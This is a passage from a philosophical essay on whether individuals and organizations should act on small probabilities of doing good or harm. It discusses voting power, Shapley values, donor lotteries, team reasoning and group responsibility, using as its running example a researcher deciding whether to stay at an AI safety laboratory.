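Including everyone avoids these dilemmas, but it makes the right choice in one place depend on what people are doing far away. Most people would expect the choice between two programs on Earth not to depend on events in a distant galaxy that neither program can affect. Philosophers call this principle separability. A foundation that counted every other funder would violate it in a small way. It might fund a program after learning that nine foundations abroad were considering similar ones, but reject the same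 program if those nine had closed, even though the program's own effects would be the same. If the collective were large enough, the foundation might never ignore a small chance.

The violation of separability may not be a decisive objection. Kosonen reports a proof by the philosopher Jeffrey Russell that separability is inconsistent with stochastic dominance, the principle behind the coin example, if a large enough gain far away can always make up for a loss nearby. Anyone who accepts that assumption has to give up one of the two principles, whatever they think about collectives.

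A more practical problem is that nobody knows how many other agents face similar small chances. Kosonen notes that a foundation's assumption about this can seem to justify itself. Suppose a foundation thinks there is a tiny probability that countless others are in its position. If it ignores that possibility, it will conclude that the collective is small and the possibility was safe to ignore, but if it takes the possibility seriously, its estimate of the collective becomes very large, which seems to justify taking it seriously. Unlike the crews on distant planets, a foundation can at least ask other funders in its field what they are planning.

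Kosonen also leaves open whether the other agents have to act or only have to face the choice. If nine of the ten foundations have already refused, it would be odd for the tenth to rely on a combined chance of 1 in 50,000, because only its own 1 in 500,000 is left. The chances must also be separate. If all ten foundations fund the same method, their chances don't add up, just as they don't for a crowd of people who all pay the same mugger.

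### Small risks that many organizations cause

Organizations can also ignore small chances of causing harm. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each run experiments with an independent 1 in 200,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic that ends civilization. Each laboratory's risk is below Condorcet's threshold, but if they all ignore it, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.5% in one year and 39% over a century. Kosonen describes a similar case in which many asteroids are approaching Earth. Each is very unlikely to hit, but at least one probably will. A crew that can stop only one asteroid and ignores unlikely outcomes sees no reason to fire.

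An example from Thoma shows how much harm can depend on whether a choice is made for one case or for many. A self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the side of the road. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. A driver who ignored every risk below 1% would see no difference between the two options. But if a manufacturer's cars face the same situation 100,000 times, it can expect about 300 deaths from staying in the lane and 200 from changing.

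An organization that relies on a collective's chance of doing good should count the collective's chance of doing harm in the same way. Suppose a laboratory's safety research is one of 100 equal projects that together lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and its new AI model is one of 100 equal models that together raise the risk by 2 points. If the laboratory counts the whole field's benefit but only its own share of the harm, it compares a reduction of 1 point with an increase of 0.02, and its work looks very beneficial. If it counts only its own share of both, it lowers the risk by 0.01 points and raises it by 0.02. Counting the whole field for both gives a reduction of 1 point and an increase of 2, so the harm is twice the benefit either way.

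Adding up the risks is a mistake when they have a common cause. Suppose the 1,000 laboratories all use the same containment system, and there is a 1 in 200,000 chance that it has a hidden flaw that would make them all leak. The total risk is then 1 in 200,000, the same as for one laboratory. Closing one laboratory would not reduce that risk, because the others would still leak. A regulator who checked the laboratories one at a time would therefore find that none of them adds to the risk, and would have to examine the shared system to find it.

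## A member's chance of making a difference through the organization

People affect an organization's results by influencing what it decides and by doing part of its work. A member's marginal chance is therefore

m = d × c + w,

where d is the probability that the member is decisive, meaning that her vote or advice changes what the organization decides. The second term, c, is how much that decision changes the probability of a good outcome, and w is how much her own work changes it.

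Suppose a foundation's board is voting on the billion-dollar program that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. If the foundation would otherwise leave the money in the bank, c is 1 in 100,000. If it would otherwise fund a second program with a 1 in 200,000 chance, c is the difference between the two chances, which is 1 in 200,000.

### One vote on a board of nine

If the board has nine members and decides by majority, one member's vote is decisive when the other eight split four to four. If each of the eight votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no, 70 of the 256 equally likely combinations of votes are even splits. The probability d that her vote is decisive is therefore 70/256, or about 27%. Multiplying d by 1 in 100,000 gives her about a 1 in 366,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe with her vote.

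The 27% is her voting power on the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) explains that this measure is the share of all possible votes in which a voter is decisive, and that by design it excludes any information about the other voters' preferences. A real board member usually knows something about her colleagues. If each of them votes yes with probability p, the chance of a four-to-four split is 70 × p⁴ × (1 − p)⁴.

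| Probability that each of the other eight votes yes | Chance of being decisive | Chance of preventing the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 1 in 366,000 |
| 0.7 | 14% | 1 in 735,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 1 in 22 million |
| Unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely | 11% | 1 in 900,000 |

The last row gives the Shapley-Shubik index, another standard measure. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) notes that both measures are probabilities of being decisive, under different assumptions about the other voters. The choice of assumption matters more in larger groups. In an organization with a million voting members, treating every vote as a coin toss gives each member about a 1 in 1,250 chance of being decisive. Lewis cites work on elections that puts the chance at between 1 and 10 divided by the number of voters, depending on how close the race is, or between 1 in a million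 and 1 in 100,000 for a million voters.

The figures also change with what a member knows and whom she can persuade. If she votes last and has heard four yeses and four noes, her chance of making a difference is the program's full 1 in 100,000, but if she has heard five yeses, it is zero. If she can always bring one colleague with her, they decide the result when three or four of the other seven vote yes, which happens 55% of the time on the coin-toss assumption. If all nine members follow the same staff memo, no single vote is decisive, and the person who wrote the memo may have more influence than anyone on the board.

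To reach Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768, a board member would need at least a 69% chance of being decisive. A director who decides alone meets that requirement, but a member with one of nine votes falls well short of it under every assumption in the table.

Deciding whether to join the board is different from deciding how to vote, because if she declines the seat, someone else will fill it and may vote as she would have nine times out of ten. On the coin-toss assumption, taking the seat then changes the decision only 2.7% of the time, which gives her a chance of about 1 in 3.7 million. Even this assumes that she is right whenever the two would disagree.

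### Founders and employees

A founder who makes all the decisions, and without whom the organization would not exist, has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of making a difference as the organization. Her chance is lower if someone else would soon have started a similar organization.

A junior employee makes a difference mainly through her own work. Suppose her project accounts for 1% of what the organization achieves, which gives the project a 1 in 10 million chance of making a difference. If she had turned the job down, the organization would have hired someone 95% as good. She therefore adds 5% of the project's effect, so her own chance is 1 in 200 million. The founder's chance is 2,000 times as large. A full estimate would also include the jobs that she and the other candidate would each have done instead.

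*Shapley values* (2019), a blog post on measuring impact, gives an extreme case. An organization has a position that will produce 100 units of good if somebody fills it, and seven equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. No single applicant adds anything, because any of the other six would do the job as well. The organization adds all 100 units, because without it there would be no position.

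### Why the members' chances don't add up

If each of the nine board members claims the program's whole chance of 1 in 100,000, their claims add up to nine times the actual chance. This double counting can lead to bad decisions as well as inflated reports. Suppose a member's only work for the foundation is voting, and she could leave for a job that would give her a 1 in 200,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe herself. If she credits herself with the whole 1 in 100,000, she will stay, even though her vote's chance is only 1 in 366,000 and she could do more good in the other job.

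Correct figures can also add up to more than the total, as they did for the 100 donors who paid for a computer. On the coin-toss assumption, each of the nine members has a 27% chance of being decisive, and the unrounded chances add up to 2.46. The board splits five to four 49% of the time, and all five members of the majority are then decisive, because any of them could have reversed the result. With any other split, nobody is decisive. The 2.46 is the average number of decisive members per vote, so it can exceed one.

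The philosophers Leif Wenar and William MacAskill disagreed about the same issue in the case of bednets. MacAskill claimed that a donor saves a life. Wenar objected, asking whether the donor deserves all the credit for rescuing a Malawian boy from malaria. The people who invented the nets made a difference, and so did the boy's mother, who chose to trust the aid workers and use the net. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends MacAskill. Several people can each have done something necessary to save the boy, and their contributions don't have to add up to one life. If two of three judges vote for a debater, for example, she and both judges are each necessary for her win.

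A reader of that post suggested that Wenar was asking how to share credit fairly, whereas MacAskill's figure helps a donor decide what to do. That seems right, and it removes much of the disagreement. A donor can truthfully say that the boy would have died without her gift and still accept that she deserves only part of the credit.

### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides a group's result among its members so that the shares add up to the total. A member's share is the average amount by which the result improves when she joins, taken over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

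Nine board members can vote yes in 362,880 different orders. In every order, the fifth yes vote gives the program its majority, so the member who casts it gets credit for the whole result. Each member is fifth in one-ninth of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one-ninth of 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 900,000.

| Figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Should the board fund the program? |
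| 1 in 366,000 | How much difference can a member expect her vote to make? |
| 1 in 900,000 | How much of the credit should each member get? |

The middle figure depends on how her colleagues are likely to vote, but the other two don't.

In the hiring example, the Shapley value gives the organization 87.5 of the 100 units and each of the seven applicants about 1.8. (The post gives 85.71 and 2.38, which are correct for six applicants.) These figures may be a reasonable way to acknowledge that somebody had to do the job, but an applicant choosing between this job and another offer should still consider that the organization can easily replace her.

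The Shapley value can also divide blame. *Shapley values* gives the example of ten people who each release a copy of the language model GPT-2, where the first release does all the damage. The harm would have been the same if any one of them had held back, yet it would be odd to blame nobody. The Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the harm.

One drawback of the Shapley value as a measure of credit is that it ignores effort. A sequel to the post, *Shapley Values II* (2020), describes a project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter hears about it and calls Anna, who provides all the money and does all the work. If both the call and the work were necessary, Peter gets half the credit, as much as he would have got for paying half the money and doing half the work.

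Another drawback, especially for organizations, is that the result depends on whether one treats an organization as a single agent or as many. In one example in *Shapley values*, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders persuade another 500,000 to come forward. If the government counts as one agent, the charity gets credit for half of the additional vaccinations, or 250,000. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for only one-eleventh, or about 45,000, even though the same number of people are persuaded and vaccinated. A foundation could likewise increase its share of the credit for a joint project by listing each of its necessary departments separately, without doing any more good.

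### Parfit's rescue missions

*Shapley values* also recommends using these shares to decide what to do. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. Together they could pay for a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good, or each could pay for a separate $1,000 project worth 10 units. The separate projects produce more in total, 20 units, but the joint project can look better to each donor because all 15 units depend on her gift if the other donor also gives to it. If they compare Shapley values, each donor's share is 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so they choose the separate projects.

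Derek Parfit gave a strong argument against deciding by one's share of the good a group does in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book. In his First Rescue Mission, a hundred miners are trapped by rising water, and four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. Three people are on their way, and I could be the fourth. I could also go elsewhere and save ten other people by myself, in which case a fifth person would take my place on the platform.

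Four people are enough to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and I could save ten other people elsewhere. If I join the four anyway, my share of the hundred lives is 20. Since 20 is more than 10, I would join them if I followed a rule of maximizing my share, and ten people would die needlessly. If I go elsewhere, the five of us save 110 people instead of 100. A job applicant whom an organization could easily replace is in much the same position, because her share of its success may be large even if her joining changes nothing.

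I can make the opposite mistake when nobody can replace me. In Parfit's Second Rescue Mission, saving 100 people takes all four available rescuers, but I could instead save 50 others on my own. My share of the joint rescue is only 25 people, so under the rule I should leave. If I do, 50 more people die than if I had stayed.

*Shapley Values II* replies that Shapley values handle both cases correctly if the calculation includes what I could do alone. In the First Rescue Mission, my Shapley value is 28 if I go elsewhere and 26 if I join the others, so I should go elsewhere. The two calculations differ only in the total number of lives saved, 110 or 100, and my value differs by two because the method divides the ten extra lives equally among the five of us. The Shapley value gives the right answer here, but anyone who knows the totals can get the same answer by comparing them directly.

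The philosopher Toby Ord made a related objection, which the sequel quotes. If the other donor has already paid her $1,000 toward the joint project, my money can complete it and add 15 units, or go to a separate project and add 10. I should complete it, even though my share of the credit would be only 7.5. Ord suggests applying Shapley values only when other people's decisions are still open, and treating settled decisions as facts about the world. The sequel answers that other funders could exploit a donor who follows this advice by committing first to projects they want her to help fund. This is a real danger among funders who deal with one another year after year, but a donor can allow for it without dividing the credit, by counting how her choice today will affect what others do later.

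*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* considers four people who could save 100 lives together or 50 each by working separately. If one person's leaving would lead the others to leave too, she should leave, because 200 people will then survive instead of 100. If the others will attempt the joint rescue whatever she does, she should join them, because that saves 100 people and leaving would save only 50.

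Each piece of advice is correct, but it doesn't guarantee the best result. If all four expect the others to join, all four will join and save 100 people when they could have saved 200. None of them can improve the result by acting alone. They need to compare the two plans and choose one together, which an organization with a director or a vote can do.

### Buying a chance to direct a large sum

Donor lotteries are a useful test of whether access to a larger sum gives a donor a larger effect. In *If big donors have much better opportunities than small donors*, Shulman (2014) proposed that small donors could exchange a gift for a 1/n chance of making a gift n times as large. *Donor lotteries* (Shulman, 2016) announced a lottery in which each $1,000 bought a 1% chance of choosing where about $100,000 would go. Eighteen people contributed a total of $45,650. In January 2017 a public random number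 generator selected the winner, who had contributed $5,050. Later lotteries were larger, and according to *donor lotteries*, one drawn in January 2023 had a prize of $2 million.

In a much larger lottery, Shivani's $10,000 would buy a 1 in 100,000 chance of directing $1 billion. If she won, she could fund the whole AI safety program and have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Before the draw, her chance of preventing it is therefore 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 billion. She would have the same chance if she gave the $10,000 directly to the program, because the lottery multiplies her money by 100,000 but gives her only a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning.

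Shulman makes the same point about money. If ten donors put in $10,000 each and one of them, drawn at random, directs the full $100,000, each has a 90% chance of losing control of $10,000 and a 10% chance of gaining control of another $90,000. On average, each donor still controls $10,000. A member who claims her organization's whole chance of success as her own is like a donor who counts the full $100,000 as hers before the draw.

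A board seat is also like a lottery ticket in that it gives its holder some chance of controlling the whole budget. But five board members can be decisive in the same vote, so board members' chances of being decisive can add up to more than one, while ticket holders' chances add up to exactly one because only one ticket can win.

Lotteries can still be worthwhile if a large gift does more good per dollar than a small one. For example, if $2,000 worth of research would let a donor do 30% more good with each dollar, it wouldn't be worth buying for a $1,000 gift. But the winner of a $100,000 lottery would gain the equivalent of $30,000, or $28,000 after paying for the research. A $1,000 ticket has a 1% chance of winning, so on average it does as much good as a direct gift of $1,280. The ticket does more good because the donor needs to do the research only after winning. *Risk-neutral donors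 should plan to make bets at the margin* calculates that buying a 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 chance this way cuts the expected cost of research per dollar by over 99%. A large donor may also be able to pay for a new position or organization that a small gift couldn't support.

When returns diminish, the lottery does harm. Shulman points out that a charity with a $50,000 budget may well prefer a guaranteed $10,000 to a 10% chance of $100,000. He suggests that small donors aim for sums between $50,000 and $500,000, and warns against merging all donations into one fund, because a single mishap could affect everything and donors might overlook good local opportunities.

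The imaginary billion-dollar lottery is also a problem for people who ignore small probabilities. If Shivani uses Condorcet's threshold, her 1 in 100,000 chance of winning is large enough to count, and so is the program's 1 in 100,000 chance of success if she wins. She therefore has a reason to buy a ticket if she considers the two probabilities separately, but if she multiplies them first, she gets 1 in 10 billion and ignores it.

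## Whether membership gives a reason to act on the organization's chance

A member is usually much less likely to make a difference than her organization is. But several philosophers think that what a group can do together affects what its members should do, even when no member changes much alone. Their arguments are easier to judge when applied to a single case, such as a researcher deciding whether to stay at an AI safety laboratory.

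Nora is one of 500 researchers in a program that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. All 500 contribute equally, so her share of that chance is 1 in 500,000. If she left, the laboratory would replace her with someone 95% as good, so her own chance of preventing the catastrophe by staying is only 5% of her share, or 1 in 10 million. She also has an offer from a public health agency, where she would certainly save ten people whom nobody else would save.

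If Nora maximizes expected value, her own chance is enough reason to stay at the laboratory, since a 1 in 10 million chance of saving 8 billion people is worth 800 lives in expectation. But if she ignores chances below Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768, she should ignore her own and take the health job. The laboratory's chance is far above that threshold, so she would stay if she could use it instead of her own.

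### What a member might borrow

Nora could borrow any of these from the laboratory:

- its estimate, by treating the figure of 1 in 1,000 as evidence about how well the program works;
- its chance, by using 1 in 1,000 in place of her own 1 in 10 million when she decides;
- its responsibility, by accepting a share of its duties and of the credit or blame for what it does.

Borrowing the estimate is the easiest to defend. Suppose Nora thought the program's chance of success was 1 in 10,000, which made her own 1 in 100 million. If she learns that the laboratory's figure rests on evidence she hasn't seen, she may accept it and raise her estimate of her own chance to 1 in 10 million, but that is still her chance and not the program's. She doesn't need to be a member to reason this way, since an outsider who trusted the laboratory's judgment could do the same.

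Treating the organization's chance of success as one's own is much harder to defend, because all 500 researchers could count the same 1 in 1,000 chance. Doing so requires an argument that the group's chance is the right one for a member to use.

### Asking what "we" should do

In standard decision theory, each person asks what she should do, given what the others will do. In team reasoning, she asks what the group should do and then does her part. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, explain the difference with a game called Hi-Lo, in which two players separately choose "high" or "low", with example payoffs shown below.

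| | Other player chooses high | Other player chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| You choose high | 2 each | 0 each |
| You choose low | 0 each | 1 each |

It seems obvious that both players should choose high, and in experiments the great majority do. But standard theory can't derive this from the players' rationality alone. With these payoffs, a player should choose high only if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will. The same is true of the other player, and the theory allows each to expect the other to choose low. A team reasoner chooses high because she sees that the two of them do best if both choose high.

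Gold and Sugden present this as an inference. A member should do her part in a plan if the following are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on:

- each member thinks of the group as a single agent with a single objective, which Gold and Sugden call identifying with the group;
- each member wants that objective achieved as fully as possible;
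- this plan achieves it better than any other.

An informal team may not meet the last condition. If Nora and a colleague could run an experiment equally well, there are two equally good plans, and neither can infer that they should start. A laboratory can solve this by assigning the experiment to Nora. It can also make the conditions common knowledge. Gold and Sugden suggest imagining group reasoning as an open meeting where someone announces each premise and everyone acknowledges it, and a laboratory can hold such a meeting.

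An organization also gives its members a standing decision to work from. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, describe an intention as something like a default plan, which people reconsider only in special circumstances. Once the laboratory has adopted its program, Nora doesn't have to decide each week whether her experiment is worth doing. But research rarely goes to plan, and doing her part includes telling her colleagues when the results suggest that they should change the program.

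Team reasoning therefore gives Nora a good reason to do her assigned work while she belongs to the team. It is less clear that it gives her a reason to stay, because the team can also consider a plan in which she leaves.

| Plan | Chance of preventing the catastrophe | Other lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nora stays | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| Nora leaves and the laboratory replaces her | 1 in 1,000, minus 1 in 10 million | 10 |

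A team that maximizes expected value will want Nora to stay. For a team that ignores small chances, the answer depends on which options it compares. If it compares the two plans, it ignores the difference of 1 in 10 million and sends her to save the ten people. It could then let all 500 researchers leave in the same way, one at a time, although replacing all of them would reduce its chance of preventing the catastrophe by 1 in 20,000, which it would consider too large to ignore.

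The team gets a different answer if it compares each plan with doing nothing, a method that Kosonen calls Baseline State Discounting. Both plans then have a chance of about 1 in 1,000, which is far above the threshold, so the team counts both chances in full, including the small gap between them, and keeps Nora. Team reasoning can give someone who ignores small chances a reason to stay, but only with the right method of discounting. Baseline State Discounting has its own faults, since it led the space agency to choose the worse program.

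Gold and Sugden argue that a person can't reason as a separate agent and as part of a larger one at the same time. Nora is already reasoning as a member when she asks how the laboratory should use its 500 researchers, but as an individual when she asks what to do with her career. Team reasoning starts from the premise that she identifies with the laboratory, so she can't use it to decide whether she should.

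Some of Nora's colleagues may not identify with the laboratory either, since they may work there only for the salary. Gold and Sugden start by assuming common knowledge of identification, but later relax this assumption. Roth argues that if team reasoning is different from individual reasoning, a team reasoner must be entitled to expect, without relying on evidence, that others are reasoning as a team. At a laboratory, Nora can get plenty of evidence that her colleagues will do their jobs. But she can also use that evidence to work out how much her own job adds, and then individual reasoning may be all she needs.

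### Duties that come with a job

Another argument for staying starts from the organization's duties. Suppose the laboratory has promised a government that it will test a model before releasing it. The laboratory can keep that promise only through its staff, so its duty would achieve nothing unless the duty gave some of them a reason to act.

*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) argues that an organization can be responsible for what it does if it can make moral judgments and act on them, has access to the relevant information, and controls its choices. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had very poor safety standards, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. If the company can be responsible in its own right, it can be held responsible for the part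 of the harm that no individual answers for.

List denies that such responsibility can simply be divided among the members. He thinks a company's actions are not its employees' actions, just as a person's actions are not the actions of her muscles. Employees can be responsible for roles they knowingly and voluntarily play, such as carrying out a decision, authorizing it or designing the organization. But their shares need not add up to the organization's responsibility.

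A member can also share responsibility for a decision without having been decisive. If a nine-member board approves a reckless release by seven votes to two, no single vote changed the result. List mentions a test from the legal literature that asks whether an act was a necessary part of some set of acts that was enough to produce the outcome. Five yes votes are enough to approve the release but four are not, so each of the seven yes votes passes the test.

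These arguments support Nora treating the laboratory's responsibility as her own, within limits. If she runs the promised tests, she should run them carefully and not walk out halfway through. But she has this duty because of her job, and if she gives notice and hands the tests to a competent successor, the laboratory can still keep its promise. The laboratory's duties therefore affect how she should leave more than whether she should leave.

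### When a group's reason becomes a member's reason

*What We Together Ought to Do* (Dietz 2016) examines the step from what a group should do to what each member should do. It covers any people who could act together, not just organizations. Even if we together ought to do something, it doesn't follow that each of us ought to do our part, because the others may not cooperate. If two people should paint a house together and one abandons the project, it is pointless for the other to keep mixing the paint.

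Doing one's part can also be disastrous. Dietz uses a case in which two people can save up to a million lives.

| | You do A | You do B |
|---|---|---|
| I do A | 100 saved | All die |
| I do B | All die | All saved |

Suppose you and I would save a million people if we both did B and 100 if we both did A, but no one if I did B while you did A. Together we ought to do B, but if you are going to do A, I had better do A as well. A weaker principle would give me some reason to do my part in B even then. If this reason were only a thousandth as strong as our reason to save a million people, it would still be as strong as a reason to save 1,000. It would outweigh my reason to save 100, so I would do B and everyone would die.

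Even when others cooperate, a member may have something more important to do. If you and I are on our way to rescue two strangers and I learn that my child is in danger, I may leave to save my child. Dietz therefore proposes only that if some fact gives a group a reason to act, and the group will act if I do my part, then I have a reason to do my part, though other reasons may outweigh it.

He adds a condition against double counting. If I help you save someone's life, I am acting so that a life is saved, and so are the two of us together. These are two descriptions of the same good, so I don't have more reason to help you than to save a different person by myself.

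Dietz argues from this condition that our general collective reasons to do good may never change what any of us should do. If a good result of joint action depends on what I do, I already have a personal reason to produce it, and the group's reason adds nothing. If it doesn't, the result will come about whatever I choose, so it counts equally in favor of all my options.

Nora adds only 1 in 10 million to the laboratory's 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and she has already counted that contribution. The rest of the chance remains whether she stays or leaves, so it gives her no reason to prefer either. The argument assumes that her colleagues would agree to a plan in which she leaves and they carry on. Dietz leaves open whether group-based reasons require such agreement. If they don't, he thinks his conclusion holds without exception.

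Dietz's argument may not apply to someone who ignores small chances, because he mostly sets uncertainty aside and assumes that individuals already have reason to produce whatever good depends on them. If Nora ignores her 1 in 10 million chance, she has no such reason, so the group's reason would not be redundant. But Dietz doesn't decide whether a member's reason is as strong as the group's or only a share of it, so the strength of hers is unclear. If it is as strong, 500 researchers each claim the same 1 in 1,000 chance. If each gets an equal share, hers is 1 in 500,000, which is still below Condorcet's threshold.

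Dietz's conclusion doesn't apply to every kind of reason. In one of his cases, two people shoot an innocent victim, and either shot alone would have killed. Neither person's choice changes whether the victim dies, but together they kill someone, which gives them a collective reason not to shoot. This reason is about what the group would be doing, so no personal reason duplicates it. Dietz thinks it can therefore affect what each of them should do.

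Similarly, if Nora's laboratory is about to break its promise and release an untested model, she may have a reason not to take part even if her colleagues can release it without her. Membership therefore gives her a clearer reason to refuse to take part in wrongdoing than to stay for a small chance of doing good.

Dietz still thinks it matters what groups ought to do, because two people who only respond to each other's choices may settle on A in the table above. The philosopher Julia Nefsky, whom Dietz quotes, doubts that it means much to say a group did wrong if no individual had reason to act differently. Saying that a group did wrong is easier to defend when the group is an organization, because its board can change the plan in response.

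### Judging only the options one has

A person who judges actions only by their effects on people's welfare has a more basic objection to treating the laboratory's chance of success as Nora's own. That person would compare the possible results of Nora's options, which are to stay or to leave. The 1 in 1,000 is the difference between the program existing and not existing, and Nora can't choose between those. Giving that figure any weight of its own would require caring about something besides welfare, such as fairness or being part of a joint effort.

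The objection is a problem for anyone who accepts the rule of ignoring a 1 in 10 million chance but avoids its consequences by switching to the group's chance. It doesn't show that the rule is right, and the rule might be mistaken for other reasons.

Kosonen considers two replies that a person concerned only with welfare could accept. One relies on evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by the results an agent should expect after learning that she has performed them, even if the acts don't cause those results. If Nora's colleagues think as she does, her decision to leave is evidence that many of them will too. Suppose she gives the program a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and learning that she has left would lower her estimate to 0.9 in 1,000. The difference, 1 in 10,000, is above Condorcet's threshold.

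As Kosonen points out, this works only if a person's choice is strong enough evidence of what others will do. Nora can ask her colleagues about their plans, and once she knows them, she learns little more from her own choice.

The other reply uses rule consequentialism, which tells people to follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. A rule that let researchers ignore their own contributions might have terrible results if everyone followed it. Nora can answer that she doesn't choose the rules that everyone else follows, which weakens the argument as a reason for her to stay. The laboratory's leaders do choose rules for their staff, so the argument gives them a reason not to let each team dismiss its own effect as too small to count.

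### Joining in

Cullity's *Participatory Moral Reasons* begins with the ordinary thought that when other people are doing something worthwhile together, there is a reason to join in on the same terms. This is why people feel some pressure to pick up their litter at the beach or put money in a museum's collection box. The reason need not depend on how much difference one person makes, and is largely a matter of fairness to those already contributing.

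Cullity counts an activity as joint action if each contributor means to contribute to an end that the group attains collectively, as when an orchestra plays a symphony. The contributors don't need a collective decision-making procedure and may have different motives. People who pay taxes only because they fear a penalty can still be contributing to public services. A research field could therefore act jointly even though it isn't a group agent, and so could a laboratory where some people work only for the money.

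In this argument, Nora uses the laboratory's chance of success to judge whether its work deserves support, not to calculate how much good she would do by staying. A joint action is worthwhile if the group has good enough reasons to do it. Nora might reasonably think that a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe justifies the program, but she would not think so if the chance were 1 in a trillion.

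Even then Nora has only some reason to stay. Cullity thinks that someone who doesn't join in must be able to say why, and that other reasons can outweigh the reason to participate. When a joint action is meant to help others, the complaint against someone who stays out is that she doesn't see its importance or prefers to leave the work to others. Neither complaint seems fair to Nora if she leaves to save ten people and the laboratory can easily replace her.

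The result also depends on which joint action Nora has in mind. Cullity asks how a donor to victims of an earthquake in Haiti should think of the group he would be joining. Oxfam's humanitarian record might be good while the overall record of Western interventions in Haiti is bad. Cullity answers that a group consists of the people who mean to contribute to the same aim, and that one person can contribute to several nested groups at once. Nora could see herself as contributing to the safety program, the whole laboratory or the field of AI safety. If the laboratory also builds dangerous models, she may prefer to count only the safety program. But her work may also help the laboratory sell those models, whatever she intends.

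An obvious question about participation is why it should matter if one's own part is superfluous. Nefsky has criticized arguments that rely on participation alone, and her own view, which Kosonen describes, is that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to whether it happens. It can do so under these conditions:

- it is still uncertain whether the result will happen;
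- whether it happens could depend partly on whether enough people act in this way;
- it is still uncertain whether enough people will.

Nefsky uses voting as an example. She thinks the main reason to vote for the better candidate is that more votes are needed, nobody can be sure there will be enough, and each one is progress toward electing that candidate. In her view, the reason is not mainly the minuscule chance that one vote will decide the election.

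On this view, Nora's reason to stay depends on the laboratory's circumstances. Staying could help if the program might fail because too few researchers are willing to work on it. But if the laboratory has many qualified applicants, enough people will do the work without her, so her part may be superfluous. The account explains how a contribution can matter even if it doesn't change the outcome, but Nora still has to weigh helping in this sense against saving ten people for certain.

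It also may not fit her case. Kosonen notes that Nefsky distinguishes collective problems from cases in which each person has a tiny chance of triggering a result regardless of what the others do. Each asteroid crew has such a chance. If the 500 researchers are each trying a separate idea that could succeed alone, their work is closer to the asteroid case than to an election.

### When no single departure matters

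In some organizations, one member's departure makes no difference to the organization's chance of success. Suppose the safety program needs 400 of its 500 researchers, and 150 leave for health jobs before the laboratory can replace any of them. The program collapses, and it would have collapsed even if any one of the 150 had stayed. In their new jobs they each save ten people, or 1,500 in all, but the program's 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe was worth 8 million lives in expectation.

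Killoren and Williams (2013), in *Group Agency and Overdetermination*, argue that when no individual's action affects a bad outcome, the individuals sometimes make up a group agent that violates a moral obligation even though no member violates one. They apply the idea to climate change and elections. On their view, the laboratory might be wrong to let its program collapse even though no researcher was wrong to leave.

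This argument counts against treating the laboratory's chance of success as a researcher's own, even though the group makes a difference that no member makes. If the group can fail in its duty while every member meets hers, then the group's duty to keep the program going doesn't give each researcher a duty to stay. Dietz's shooters each have a reason not to take part in a killing, but that is compatible with Killoren and Williams's claim, because their claim covers only some cases and a reason is weaker than an obligation.

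The best solution is for the laboratory to coordinate the departures. It can ask who is thinking of leaving, release up to 100 people, and offer the rest more pay or longer contracts. Nora can't do this alone, but she can tell her managers about her plans early enough for them to act.

### When Nora and the laboratory disagree

What Nora should do if she doubts the laboratory's figure depends on what she wants to borrow.

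| Argument | What it lets Nora borrow |
|---|---|
| Team reasoning | The laboratory's chance, when she compares plans for the whole group |
| Duties that come with a job | Responsibility for her assigned role |
| Participation | The laboratory's chance, when she judges whether its work is worthwhile, and responsibility for a fair share of that work |
| Helping without making a difference | Neither its chance nor its responsibility, only a reason of her own to contribute |
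| Overdetermination | Nothing, because the responsibility may belong to the laboratory alone |

None of these arguments gives her a reason to believe the laboratory's estimate. Suppose she thinks the program's chance is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000. Her own chance is then 1 in 10 billion, which is worth 0.8 lives in expectation, so she should take the health job even if she maximizes expected value.

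She should first consider whether the laboratory knows something she doesn't. Even a little deference can change her decision. If she takes a weighted arithmetic average that gives the laboratory's figure 10% of the weight, her estimate of the program's chance rises to about 1 in 9,900, so staying is worth about 81 lives and she should stay. If she takes a geometric average with the same weights, staying is worth only 1.6 lives and she should take the health job. Once she has accounted for the laboratory's evidence and reasoning, membership gives her no further reason to move toward its figure.

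If Nora's job is to rank projects for the laboratory, she can still accept its estimate of 1 in 1,000 for that purpose while believing the chance is 1 in a million, much as Ben could accept the grant board's decision. When she decides whether to keep the job, she isn't acting for the laboratory, so she should use her own credence.

Team reasoning helps Nora less here, because it requires common knowledge that the laboratory's plan is the best one, and she doesn't believe it is. Kosonen also leaves open how Collective Difference-Making should work when people assign different probabilities to the same events. Nora's responsibilities depend less on the disagreement. She should still run the promised tests carefully, whatever she thinks of the program's chance of success.

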